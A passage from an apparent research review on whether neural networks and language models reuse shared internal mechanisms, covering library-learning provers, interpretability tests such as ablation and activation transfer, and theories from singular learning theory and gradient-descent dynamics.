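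Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' 2025 study of LEGO-Prover also distinguishes using a lemma in one proof from reusing it in several. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a retrieved lemma word for word, so the model could use the lemmas it was given, but no lemma appeared word for word in two proofs. To detect looser borrowing, the researchers measured how much of a lemma's text would have to change for it to appear in a proof. Retrieved lemmas were more similar than other lemmas to parts of individual proofs, but they were no more likely to resemble parts of two different proofs.

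These audits do not establish that language models are incapable of building useful libraries. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions TroVE faced were too varied, and that standard Python libraries already covered what they had in common. Two later systems do reuse what they store:

- Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DreamProver*, built a system that alternates between proving theorems and condensing the results into fewer than 100 general lemmas. On new theorems in three areas of mathematics, it used an average of 58% of its lemmas, and 71% of its successful proofs relied on at least one. It proved 104 of 154 inequalities with its library and 55 without it. In the other two areas, most of the lemmas it used appeared in only one new proof, but they had come from different theorems, so even one appearance is a case of transfer.
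- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBase*, built a library for proving that programs meet their specifications. A general library raised the average success rate from 63.0% to 73.0% with the same 30-minute limit per task. When the models also had libraries for each type of task, at least 173 of 661 successful solutions cited a library theorem and at least 117 called library code. A function for finding the largest number in a list, for example, came from a task about a crowded waiting room and helped with one about overlapping intervals.

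Both DreamProver and VeriBase performed worse with a large library that wasn't properly consolidated than with no library. Without repeated refinement and the grouping of similar lemmas, DreamProver proved 53 inequalities, two fewer than with no library. In one test, VeriBase had an 85% success rate when it merged overlapping functions and discarded those of little use, 65% when it collected functions without this step, and 69% with no library.

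Retrieval counts can also mislead. *LAGO* (2026) reports that its agents took 79–86% of their routines from a library instead of creating new ones, but cautions that this figure doesn't show whether the retrieved content helped. Reuse can be concentrated in a few tools. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) tracks the tools that language-model agents build for themselves, and finds that the most reused tenth of tools accounted for 83% of GPT-6 Sol's later calls to reused tools and 48% of an Opus model's.

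Accuracy is not evidence of reuse, because a neural network can score perfectly even if it learns a separate copy of a part for every place it needs it. Researchers have to look at which parts a solution used, and compare the system with a version that has the same budget but cannot reuse anything. They can search a proof or program for a function by name, but they can't do this in a neural network, because its parts have no names.

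Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained small networks to compute two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate input and output neurons for each. The networks reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then froze the weights and trained a mask, a set of switches that kept only the weights needed for the first sum. When they deleted those weights from a simple feed-forward network, accuracy on the first sum fell to 20%, but accuracy on the second was still 94%. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, the figures were 2% and 100%, so both kinds of network had learned two nearly separate adders.

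### Counterparts of the synthesizer's operations

The table compares the main operations of a library-learning synthesizer with their nearest counterparts in a neural network.

| In the synthesizer | Possible counterpart in a network | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: the stored code of a function | The weights that carry out a computation | Both persist from task to task, but weights have no names or marked boundaries, and one set of weights can serve several unrelated computations. |
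| Call: a program runs the function wherever it needs it | Activity that reaches the mechanism and triggers it | The match is partial, because each layer runs at a fixed point in the pass. |
| Argument: a value supplied with the call | Activations that the mechanism reads | The match is close if earlier layers write the value in a form that the mechanism can read. |
| Refactoring: rewriting solutions to share code | Weight changes that merge two mechanisms but preserve behaviour | Training has no explicit step for this. Whether gradient descent has a similar effect is disputed. |
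| Pressure for brevity: a cost for every symbol | Limited network size, or a penalty on large weights | The match is indirect, because neither counts mechanisms. |
| Practice on self-made tasks | Training on data that a model generated | Basic training has no such phase. Developers can add one, but they do not normally build the data from the network's internal parts. |

An example from VeriBase shows how deliberate refactoring is in a synthesizer. One solution sorted numbers by their last digit. The system first moved the code that inserts a number into a sorted list into its own function. It then replaced the fixed rule, "compare last digits", with an argument, so the function could insert any kind of item by any rule. Finally, it used Lean, another proof checker, to confirm that the original program still met its specification.

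The call is the most doubtful counterpart. Suppose a model has learned that Alice's son is Bob and that Bob's wife is Carol. To find the wife of Alice's son, a program could call one lookup function twice:

*lookup*(*lookup*(Alice, son), wife)

A standard transformer runs each layer only once per pass, so early layers have to find Bob and later layers have to find Carol. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the model has stored the fact about Bob's wife only in its early layers, it can't use that fact in that pass once it has identified Bob. Writing down the intermediate answer avoids the problem, because each new token starts another pass through all the layers.

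Researchers can also change the architecture. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly instead of using separate weights at every depth as a standard transformer does. A looped transformer can therefore use the same stored fact at either step of a two-step question. To test whether this was enough, Fu and colleagues trained a small looped transformer on 5,000 invented facts about each of two separate groups of entities, along with two-step questions about the first group only. The network ran its layers twice for each question. It answered 71.1% of new two-step questions about the first group but only 8.3% of those about the second, although it had learned the facts about both groups.

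After the first pass, Fu and colleagues could read the correct intermediate entity from the network's activations with near certainty. But the vector representing it pointed in a rather different direction from the network's normal input vector for that entity. When they blended in the normal input vector at about equal strength, accuracy on both groups approached 100% with no further training. The network already had a lookup mechanism that it could apply twice. The trouble was that the first result was in a form the second application could not use properly.

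Even with this repair, a loop differs from a function call. A program can call a single function where the task requires it, but each pass of a looped transformer runs all the shared layers. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that a pass updates every position in the sequence at once and need not correspond to one step of the task.

### Five tests

The table gives five tests of whether a model that can alphabetize names and rank prices uses the same ordering mechanism for both tasks.

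| Test | Expected result with one shared mechanism | Expected result with separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap: do the same components matter in both tasks? | Ablating the components that order names also disrupts the ranking of prices, but spares tasks that involve no ordering. | Each ablation disrupts only one of the two tasks. |
| Transfer: does activity from one task work in the other? | Activity that means "descending order", copied from the name task, reverses the order of the prices. | The copied activity has no effect or produces nonsense. |
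| Single change: does changing the part once change every task that needs it? | Training the model to put names in reverse order also reverses its price rankings. | Only the order of names changes. |
| New combinations: does the part work in combinations absent from training? | A model that can convert currencies and order numbers can rank converted prices without practice. | The model can do each step but fails when it has to combine them. |
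| Merging: do separate copies become one during training? | Early in training, each task has its own mechanism. Later, both depend on the same one. | The two mechanisms remain separate throughout training. |

No single test settles the question, because each can give the expected result for some other reason.

#### Overlap

Two tasks may need the same component only because every task needs it, so a shared component does not necessarily show that they reuse a more specific part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. With one of its two methods for finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks,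 which plausibly do general work such as storing knowledge, and one was an attention head that attended mainly to the start of the text.

The choice of unit and method also affects the result. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used individual neurons instead of whole attention heads and blocks, ablating a task's own circuit did 29.4 percentage points more damage than ablating another task's. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that one method found for different tasks. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that tasks shared components much more than they shared the connections between them. A researcher could therefore report substantial reuse by counting shared components, but much less by counting shared connections.

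Circuit-finding methods also need a cutoff. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looked for circuits that reproduced 85% of the full model's performance, and notes that a different threshold could change its results. The choice of which connections to keep also affects how accurate a circuit appears. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every connection leaving a selected component, instead of only the connections in the circuit, could raise the circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

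Tasks can also share an answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that attention heads selected on a symbolic task also affected a version of it in ordinary language. Both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might weigh the evidence or only help produce the "yes" or "no". A useful control is a task with the same answer format but a different computation. If ablating the supposed ordering mechanism harms performance on that task just as much, the mechanism is probably not specific to ordering.

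#### Transfer

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, carried out a demanding transfer test on models that write code. If a model represents the function it should write, *f*, separately from the programming language, *λ*, its internal state *Z* should be approximately a sum of parts:

*Z*(*f*, *λ*) ≈ *Z*<sub>0</sub> + *Z<sub>F</sub>*(*f*) + *Z<sub>L</sub>*(*λ*)

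Here *Z*<sub>0</sub> is the part common to all tasks. For two functions *f* and *f*\* in the same language, subtracting one state from the other removes both the common part and the language part:

*Z*(*f*\*, *λ*) − *Z*(*f*, *λ*) ≈ *Z<sub>F</sub>*(*f*\*) − *Z<sub>F</sub>*(*f*)

The right-hand side does not depend on the language, so the same difference should work in any language. For example, the difference between a digit-product task and a digit-sum task, measured in other languages, should make a model write a digit-product program in Haskell when the prompt asks for a digit sum. Christensen and colleagues left the target language out when they calculated each difference. Otherwise, the edit could have carried over a copy of the function specific to that language.

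Christensen and colleagues also hid the original task description after the model had read it, then ran the resulting programs on test inputs. In three strong coding models and a recurrent language model, edits measured in other languages recovered most of the effect of edits measured in the target language. The same procedure had no comparable effect in Pythia-6.9B, an older model without extensive training on code. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts described each function in identical words, which probably contributed to the high success rate.

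This is better evidence of reuse than overlap, because the transferred activity has to produce a specific effect in its new setting. But it mainly shows that the tasks share a representation of the function. Separate mechanisms in later layers could still use that representation to produce the code for each language.

#### A single change

We can test whether a language model reuses a stored fact by editing the fact and checking whether answers that depend on it also change. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, using a method that changes the weights of one feed-forward block. For example, they might edit the model GPT-J to place the Burj Khalifa in Spain, then ask which country contains the world's tallest building. If the model used a single copy of the fact in every context, it should answer "Spain".

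When the question needed the edited fact at the second step, as it does here, changing a single layer produced the right answer in only 3.9% to 10.0% of cases, depending on the layer. Writing the same fact into six layers raised this to 39.8%. We would expect this improvement if the model looks up facts at different depths and needs a copy at each.

The six-layer edit also did a lot of damage. On a separate set of facts, the model kept its original answer about related subjects in only 17% of cases, compared with 76% after an edit to layer 5 alone. The six-layer edit also made the model's text repetitive. A change that affects every task may have altered a shared part or may have disrupted the model more generally, so the single-change test has to include tasks that the change shouldn't affect.

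A failed edit is also ambiguous, because the shared lookup mechanism may exist but have received the wrong kind of input from the edit. When the edited fact was needed at the first step, extra copies did not help. Accuracy was 28.3% after an edit to layer 5 and 23.3% after the six-layer edit. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes similar failures after fine-tuning to the new fact being stored as an answer to produce, not in a form that the next step can read. Fine-tuned models answered about 30% of these two-step questions correctly, while a method designed to write facts in a readable form did better than the original model did with its own facts. Poor results are common across editing methods. In *SUIT* (2025), three of them scored 0.19 to 0.26 on a test of whether an edit carried over to facts that it logically implied.

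Training a model on a new skill can show more clearly whether it reuses learned parts. Christensen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented functions written only in Python, and the models could then use those functions in other languages. This is consistent with a mechanism shared across languages.

#### New combinations

The combination test requires researchers to know what the training data left out. Fu and colleagues knew this because they invented the data. Their network saw every fact about the second group of entities, but never a question that combined two of them. With a commercial language model trained on much of the internet, a combination that seems new may have appeared in the training data.

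A model can also pass the combination test without reusing anything. Csordás and colleagues point out that composition and reuse are different properties. A transformer that stores every fact twice, once in its early layers and once in its later layers, could answer every two-step question. Its parts would be general enough to combine, but each step would use its own copy. Passing the combination test is evidence for a single shared mechanism only if the model also passes the transfer or single-change test.

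#### Merging

The first four tests can be run on a finished network. A network that passes them may have shared its parts from the start, or training may have merged parts that began as separate copies. Only the merging test can tell these two cases apart, and so show whether gradient descent does anything like DreamCoder's refactoring.

This test requires versions of the network saved during training. In an early version, ablating one mechanism should harm only the first task, and ablating the other should harm only the second. In a later version, one mechanism should support both tasks. Showing that circuits become more alike is not enough, because both tasks might come to depend more on general-purpose components.

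*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tracked a related measure, the share of components that recurred from one example of a task to the next, through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small language model. This share peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. It measures how consistently the model handled a single task, not whether mechanisms for different tasks merged or separated.

### When researchers find no shared part

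Researchers can miss a shared mechanism by looking in the wrong place. Christensen and colleagues trained two kinds of small transformer on artificial data in which several "languages" expressed the same functions. Both reached the same loss. Combining separately measured edits for function and language worked in 99% of trials when each token could attend only to the eight most recent tokens, but in only 9% when each token could attend to the whole sequence.

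The second result is only weak evidence that the network failed to reuse parts, because the researchers edited activity at a position after the task description, where this network kept little information. When they hid the description and left the activity unedited, the network succeeded in just 8% of trials. It may have been going back to the description whenever it needed information, and the experiment didn't test whether it shared mechanisms elsewhere. Christensen and colleagues similarly conclude that language models that fail their tests may have reusable parts that researchers would need to reach in another way.

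Circuits that look different can also do the same job, as in the copying experiments by Makou and colleagues. One way to test for this is to run the model on task A with only task B's circuit intact. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses this method because a circuit found for one task may support another even when the two tasks' circuits share few connections. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* warns, however, that task B's circuit can score well on task A partly because it leaves out components that would have pushed the model away from the right answer.

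A negative result means more if the same procedure can detect a known difference. Makou and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on two rules. Depending on a cue, the network had to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the trained networks used different groups of components for the two rules, and the circuit-finding procedure detected differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits. Its failure to find functional differences in the copying experiments is therefore unlikely to be a simple lack of sensitivity, although it could have missed specialization within individual components.

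## Theories of why gradient descent would share or duplicate parts

Gradient descent has no explicit merging step, so any tendency to share parts must have another cause. Researchers have proposed three possible causes. Simple solutions may take up more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones. A part that serves many tasks may be learned faster than a part that serves one. The training data may also fit only one set of parts. The mathematics behind these explanations describes systems much simpler than a language model, so their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

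### Simplicity: training as a search for short programs

Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, proposes that neural networks succeed because training amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here means any solution composed of simple pieces that each work on a few inputs. Many researchers informally hold some version of this idea. The ideal version of such a search is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight, but no computer can carry it out exactly. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* suggests, with many caveats, that fitting a large network by gradient descent may roughly approximate it. Furman's hypothesis matters for reuse because a program that calls one function in ten places is usually shorter than a program with ten copies of that function.

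Furman's main theoretical argument starts from the cost of representing an arbitrary function. To approximate any smooth function of *d* inputs to within an error *ε*, a broad class of methods that includes neural networks needs a number of parameters *n* that grows at least as fast as

*n* ≳ *ε*<sup>−*d*/*r*</sup>

where *r* measures how smooth the function is. With *ε* = 0.1 and *r* = 2, and ignoring constant factors, ten inputs require 10<sup>5</sup> parameters and a hundred inputs require 10<sup>50</sup>. A large photograph has about a million inputs, yet networks of practical size classify photographs well. The functions they learn must therefore have some special structure, and Furman argues that the structure is composition. If a reasonably small circuit of logic gates can compute a function, a reasonably small neural network can represent it. There are also functions with a natural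 step-by-step form that deep networks represent cheaply and shallow ones only at exponential cost.

This is a good argument that practical tasks have compact solutions, but it supports reusing intermediate results more strongly than it supports sharing mechanisms. A calculation with 30 steps, each of which adds the previous result to itself, takes 30 additions if the network keeps each result and uses it twice, but more than a billion if it recomputes each result every time it needs it. Reusing intermediate results can therefore be essential. But a network with ten separate sorting mechanisms needs only about ten times as many weights for sorting as a network with one, and a large network has room for them.

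This argument also does not establish which solution training will find. Large image classifiers can memorize a training set with random labels, so they could store a long list of answers. Yet the same networks generalize well when trained on real labels. Furman takes this to suggest that training favours simple solutions when the data allow them.

Furman acknowledges two gaps in the hypothesis. One is that programs are discrete while weights are continuous. If a network's weights change gradually until a program with an extra subroutine becomes one without it, the outputs change smoothly throughout, and no point on the path is the natural place to say that the subroutine disappeared. Outputs alone can't define the program either, because a table of stored sums and a method for adding can give the same answers.

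The other gap is in explaining how gradient descent could detect that one program is shorter than another, or reach the shorter one efficiently. Gradient descent uses only local information about how the loss changes, and even approximate versions of Solomonoff induction take exponential time. Furman speculates that programs with common structure may lie close together in weight space, so that training can build new programs out of existing ones, but there is no proof of this.

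### Simplicity as volume in weight space

Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a partial answer to both problems. It studies degenerate directions, in which the weights can move at least slightly without changing the network's output. For example, if a neuron never activates, its outgoing weights can take any value. A network with many such neurons behaves like a smaller network, and a large region of weight space implements that smaller network.

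A small calculation shows how this could favour sharing. Suppose a network must sort names and sort prices, and has two sorting mechanisms available. The mechanisms fail independently, with probabilities *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, which can each take any value from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of possible settings that keep the failure rate below 1% in both tasks.

| Arrangement | What the settings must satisfy | Share of settings |
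|---|---|---|
| One mechanism does both tasks and the other is unused | *w*<sub>1</sub> < 0.01 | 1% |
| Each task has its own mechanism | *w*<sub>1</sub> < 0.01 and *w*<sub>2</sub> < 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Both mechanisms serve both tasks, and either can cover for the other | *w*<sub>1</sub> × *w*<sub>2</sub> < 0.01 | 5.6% |

If a learner started with no preference among parameter settings and kept those that fit the data, it would keep a hundred times as many with a shared mechanism as with separate ones, and even more with two mechanisms that back each other up.

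The theory measures this effect with a number called the learning coefficient, *λ*. Near a solution, the share of settings with a loss within *ε* of the minimum shrinks roughly as *ε*<sup>*λ*</sup>. In simple cases, each weight that must be exactly right adds ½ to *λ*, and a weight that makes no difference adds nothing. A Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates it on the data, then favours solutions with a low value of

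*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* ln *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the loss per example. Like DreamCoder's objective, this adds a cost for errors to a cost for complexity. Two networks with the same outputs have the same *L*, so *λ* decides between them. With 1,000 examples, one extra weight that has to be exactly right makes a solution about 32 times less probable.

Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) applied the theory to ordinary programs in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*. They used a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that reads another machine's instructions from a tape and carries them out. They replaced each symbol of the instructions with a set of probabilities over symbols and had the machine draw a new symbol at every reading. Ordinary programs then become points in a continuous space, and the loss has a definite shape around each of them. They relate *λ*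 to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. They show that if random sampling from the Bayesian learner's probabilities finds a solution at all, it will very probably find one of low complexity. Their experiments covered only two tiny tasks, one of which was detecting whether a string contains the letter A, and they note that gradient descent has struggled to find solutions in spaces of this kind.

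Two programs can give identical outputs and still differ in the shape of the loss around them. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, derive this from the effects of misread instructions. For each instruction *i* and input *x*, they count the ways in which a single misreading of *i* would make the output wrong, and call this count *g<sub>i</sub>*(*x*). The curvature at the program is then

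½ · ∂²*H*/∂*w<sub>i</sub>*∂*w<sub>j</sub>* = E<sub>*x*</sub>[*g<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) *g<sub>j</sub>*(*x*)]

where *H* is a simplified form of the loss with the same geometry, *w<sub>i</sub>* and *w<sub>j</sub>* set the chances of misreading, and E<sub>*x*</sub> is the average over inputs. In the ordering example, suppose one instruction matters only for names and another only for prices. On every input, at least one of the two counts is zero, so the average product is zero as well. If both instructions belong to a shared routine and can each spoil the same inputs, the average is positive. Separate and shared mechanisms therefore leave different marks on the geometry, and a Bayesian learner can favour one over the other even though they make the same predictions.

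A shorter program is not always simpler in this sense. *Simple versus Short* shows that in these noisy programs, an instruction adds less complexity if the program can correct a misreading of it. A program can correct such errors by running several times and taking a majority vote. The last row of the table has a similar cause, since each of two mechanisms can tolerate more error when the other can compensate for it. The theory therefore disfavours a separate mechanism for each task, but it can favour redundancy within a task. The backup heads that take over when an experimenter ablates a name mover may be an example, although it isn't known whether neural network training favours error correction.

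*From SLT to AIT* bounds the prediction error of Bayesian learning with neural networks when the data change after training. The bound does not assume that all the data come independently from one source.

These results all describe Bayesian learners, which consider every setting of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. Furman suggests that degeneracy also affects gradient descent, because the gradient is zero along a degenerate direction and small nearby, so training has difficulty leaving such regions once it enters them. This is a plausible reason for gradient descent to end up with simple solutions, but it is much weaker than the Bayesian result because it doesn't explain how training reaches those solutions.

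### Objections to the simplicity account

A commenter named Artemy objected that a neural network already is a program. All networks with the same architecture and numerical precision have equally long descriptions, so training can't be selecting for the shortest. On this view, the hypothesis should say that training finds simple functions. Furman replied that between the weights and the function there is an effective program, which the weights specify much as the settings of a reconfigurable chip specify a circuit. Two chips can have the same number of settings while one implements a far simpler circuit.

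Without Furman's reply, the hypothesis would have no implications for reuse. A network with one ordering mechanism and a network with three can compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions would not distinguish them. But nobody has a general definition of the effective program inside a trained network. Murfet and Troiani's geometry is a candidate, although they worked it out for Turing machines.

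Another objection is that gradient descent misses some very short solutions. For example, a task might have 50 binary inputs and an answer that depends on whether an odd number of ten particular inputs are ones. A list of the ten positions describes the rule completely. But a commenter pointed out that the amount of training needed to learn such a rule grows roughly as *n*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *n* is the number of inputs and *k* the number that matter, or about 10<sup>17</sup> here. The commenter also recalled an experiment in which a network had to combine several simple judgements about images into one odd-or-even answer. Training stalled at around four judgements when the network was trained only on the final answer, but reached as many as 20 when it also received a target for each judgement.

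Furman agreed that Bayesian learning and gradient descent differ here and gave pseudorandom functions as a more extreme case. These functions have short programs, but their outputs look random to any efficient test. If gradient descent could learn them in a reasonable time, it would break the cryptography that relies on them. Furman also noted that what a network learns early can affect what it is able to learn later, which does not happen with Bayesian learning. DreamCoder's sorting program likewise depended on functions learned from easier tasks. Whether a neural network learns a solution may therefore depend as much on having easier tasks in the training data as on the solution's length.

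Artemy also objected that if simplicity alone explained how well networks generalize, the choice of architecture and adding altered copies of training examples should matter little, yet both affect generalization. For example, a transformer's layer structure can force it to keep several copies of one operation.

A commenter with a doctorate in program synthesis found the hypothesis almost obvious, but expected neural networks to be only about as modular as biological systems or programs produced by simulated evolution, with many recognizable parts and many odd, fragile connections between them. On this view, training would find fairly simple solutions, but not the simplest. This is a weaker prediction than that training reaches the minimum description length, which DreamCoder aims for, and it allows for a good deal of duplication.

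### Speed: the race between shared and private paths

Sharing could also arise with no preference for simplicity, because parts that serve more tasks receive more training. Take a path through a network that consists of two weights in series, *u* and *v*, so that its strength is *a* = *uv*. Suppose *K* tasks use the path, all of them need its strength to be 1, and each has the loss ½(1 − *a*)². The tasks' gradients add together, so gradient descent changes *u* at the rate *Kv*(1 − *a*) and *v* at the rate *Ku*(1 − *a*). If the two weights start out equal, the strength of the path follows

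d*a*/d*t* = 2*Ka*(1 − *a*)

Growth is slow at first because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, and both are small. Starting from a strength of 0.001, the path reaches 0.5 at time 3.45 if one task trains it and at time 0.86 if four tasks do.

In a variant of this model, each of the four tasks also has a private path, and its output is the sum of the private and shared paths. If every path starts at a strength of 0.001, the shared path reaches 0.994 by the time the error is gone, and each private path reaches only 0.006. The private paths stay small because the shared path has already removed the error that would have made them grow. The shared path's advantage is smaller when the paths start stronger. If they all start at 0.1, the shared path ends at 0.83 and each private path at 0.17.

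Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analysed this kind of competition in gated deep linear networks. In these networks, gates switch paths on or off for each input, and the active paths only multiply and add. The task was to carry information from any of *M* input domains to any of *M* output domains, which makes *M*² routes. Each route could have its own hidden path, or several could run through the same one. If *P* routes share a hidden layer, its strength *B*<sub>2</sub> changes according to

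*τ* d*B*<sub>2</sub>/d*t* = (*P*/*M*²) *B*<sub>1</sub>² [*S* − *B*<sub>2</sub>*B*<sub>1</sub>²*D*]

Here *B*<sub>1</sub> is the strength of the input and output layers, *S* and *D* describe correlations in the data, and *τ* sets the time scale. The term in brackets is the remaining error. The hidden layer's learning rate is proportional to *P*, and that of the input and output layers grows with √*P*. With ten input and ten output domains, *P* can range from 1 to 100, and the most widely shared path learns fastest.

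In one simulation, Saxe and colleagues gave a network seven input domains and seven output domains. They trained it on 28 of the 49 routes between them, and it then handled the other 21 perfectly. The network had learned to represent an item the same way whichever input domain it came from, so an output layer that could decode this representation for one input domain could decode it for all of them.

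With ten domains on each side, networks reliably handled new routes only once training covered about 40% of the routes. When each input domain was paired with few output domains, the shared path's lead was too small for it to dominate. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with real images. They applied transformations such as rotations and permutations to the inputs and outputs of two standard image collections, producing 1,600 tasks from one and 10,000 from the other. Networks with large starting weights learned the training routes but failed on new ones, because their initial random connections were rich enough to solve the training tasks without a common representation.

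The race requires the inputs from all the tasks to reach the shared path in a common form. Suppose the path is a table of weights, and the signal for "comes first" is (1, 0) when the network orders names and (0, 1) when it orders prices. Each task then trains only the weights that read the number it sets to 1. The gradients no longer add, so each task learns at the speed for *K* = 1, even though both use the same table. Fu and colleagues' looped transformer had a related problem when the result of one lookup was in a form that the next could not use properly.

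Saxe and colleagues' networks started from small random weights and brought their domains into a common form during training. But the domains were well suited to this, since every route required the same underlying mapping, and the researchers had set the gates in advance. A language model has to learn during training both which inputs need the same operation and where to send them. On one small task that no purely linear network can solve, a gated network with suitable gates learned at nearly the same pace as a standard network, so the gates are a reasonable simplification in that case. Saxe and colleagues leave open how a network could find the best gates itself.

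### When the data determine the parts

Neither account guarantees that a network will learn the parts that generated its data. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) studied when a network can do so in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*. A "teacher" network combined known modules to produce tasks, and a "student" learned from the teacher's demonstrations. They focused on hypernetworks, which generate another network's weights, for example by blending stored modules in proportions that depend on the task. They prove that a student can recover the modules without having to learn an exponential number of combinations.

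The training tasks must cover all the modules and connect them to one another. To cover a module, the tasks must include it in enough different mixtures to distinguish it from the modules it appears with. If modules A and B always appeared in equal amounts, the data would determine only their sum, and the student could shift any quantity from one to the other without changing its fit to the data.

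A small example shows why the modules must also be connected. A network has two neurons, each of which multiplies the input by a weight and replaces negative results with zero, and it outputs their sum. Module A has the weights (3, 0) and module C has (0, −2). Suppose the training tasks blend A with B, and C with D, but never mix the two groups. The student could store C and D with their neurons swapped, so that C becomes (−2, 0), and still get every training task right, because the order of the neurons does not affect their sum.

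If a new task then adds A to C, the correct weights are (3, −2), which give an output of 3 for an input of 1, but the student's weights are (1, 0), which give 1. The parts it learned work within each group but not when combined across groups. Training on blends that link the groups would generally rule out this solution. Few such blends are needed, since nine pairs are enough to connect ten modules that have 1,023 possible combinations.

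In Schug and colleagues' result, the student recovers the teacher's modules "up to linear transformation", which means that its modules may be mixtures of the teacher's. For example, the student might store A + B and A − B instead of A and B. It can still produce A by averaging the two, so it can combine modules just as well, but a researcher looking for a component that corresponds to A alone would not find one. In experiments that met the theoretical conditions, the learned modules also worked in new combinations in several complex environments.

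The mathematics depends on the student starting with a suitable structure. A network with enough room to store a separate solution for every training task could fit the same data without recovering any of the modules. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) takes a similar approach to reasoning in language models. Its modules are skills and the mechanisms that select and pass on intermediate information, and it gives sufficient conditions for recovering them from data. A recovered module can work wherever its local requirements are met, whereas a model that has learned a whole chain of reasoning as one fixed template can use that template only in contexts like those in training.

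### Where the accounts disagree

The simplicity and speed accounts make different predictions about copies that already exist. Suppose a network has learned a separate path for each of four tasks, and each path works perfectly. DreamCoder would merge the copies to save symbols. In the race model, the four copies remain because the error is zero, so the gradients are zero.

A penalty on large weights changes this, even though it contains no step that compares the copies. Add a penalty of *β*/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Four private paths now cost four times as much as one shared path of the same strength. The penalty also keeps each private path slightly too weak, which leaves an error of *β* in every task. The shared path responds to all four errors at once but pays the penalty only once, so while it is small it grows according to

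d*s*/d*t* = 2(*K* − 1)*βs*

where *s* is its strength. With *K* = 4 and *β* = 0.01, it takes about 104 units of time to grow from 0.001 to 0.5, and the private paths fade as it takes over. Learning a private path in the first place took only 3.45 units to reach the same strength. The long delay resembles grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has memorized its training data, and which Furman attributes to the same kind of penalty. This route to merging still needs a shared path that all four tasks can enter in a common form.

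The accounts also differ on what happens when one task is more common than another. If one of two tasks supplies 97% of the training data, its private path trains almost as fast as the shared path and carries more than 40% of the signal by the time the network has learned that task. When the two tasks are equally common, the private paths end up with about 3%. A preference for the shortest total description would favour a single path in both cases. The race instead favours whatever receives the most training early on, and the rare task's gradients are too weak to shift the balance much later.

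Researchers could look for these differences in versions of a network saved during training. If speed is the main cause of sharing, tasks should depend on common parts from when the network first learns them, and copies that work well should persist. If a pressure for simplicity acts throughout training, separate copies should keep merging long after the training error has stopped falling.

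## Training experiments where the shared structure is known

It is hard to tell how much the tasks in a commercial language model's training data have in common, but researchers who write the data themselves can know exactly. For example, they can write two tasks that need the same function, or generate hundreds of different tokens from five hidden processes, and then check whether a network shares that structure. In such experiments, some networks have shared it and others have learned separate copies.

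### Two adders where one would do

Csordás and colleagues designed their test so that one adder could compute both *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. A feed-forward network cannot use the same neurons for two sums at once, so they gave it one pair of numbers at a time and set the other inputs to zero. They presented the inputs to one version of the recurrent network in the same way. Even so, the networks learned two nearly separate adders.

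In a companion experiment, the functions differed but the inputs and outputs were the same. A network had to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result, and an extra input specified the operation. The two operations shared many weights in the input and output layers and fewer in the layers between. In both experiments, sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on how similar the calculations were.

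Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is in moving information. To reuse the adder that already handles *a* and *b*, a network must deliver *c* and *d* in the form that adder takes as input. A program does this by passing arguments. An ordinary network can move information only through its weights, which also transform it. Unless the weights have a special structure, the second pair arrives in a different form, and learning a second adder may be easier than reusing the first.

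They found similar results with simple commands. Networks learned to translate phrases such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP" from training data that included every kind of command. The researchers then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only on its own, while other actions appeared with words such as "twice". With this mask, the networks did badly on "jump twice" and similar phrases, so some of the weights used for these phrases were unnecessary for "walk twice", although the same rule covers both. This evidence is weaker than that from the adders, because the mask training penalizes every weight it keeps and may have picked out a small, narrow part of a network that also contained a more general rule.

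### The same text in several vocabularies

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) gave language models tasks that were identical except for the names of the tokens. They started with a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens and made *c* copies of it. If "apple" is token 500 in the first copy, it is token 16,884 in the second. Each training text used one copy, and each copy accounted for an equal share of the data. Nothing marked tokens 500 and 16,884 as having the same meaning, and the vectors representing them started out unrelated.

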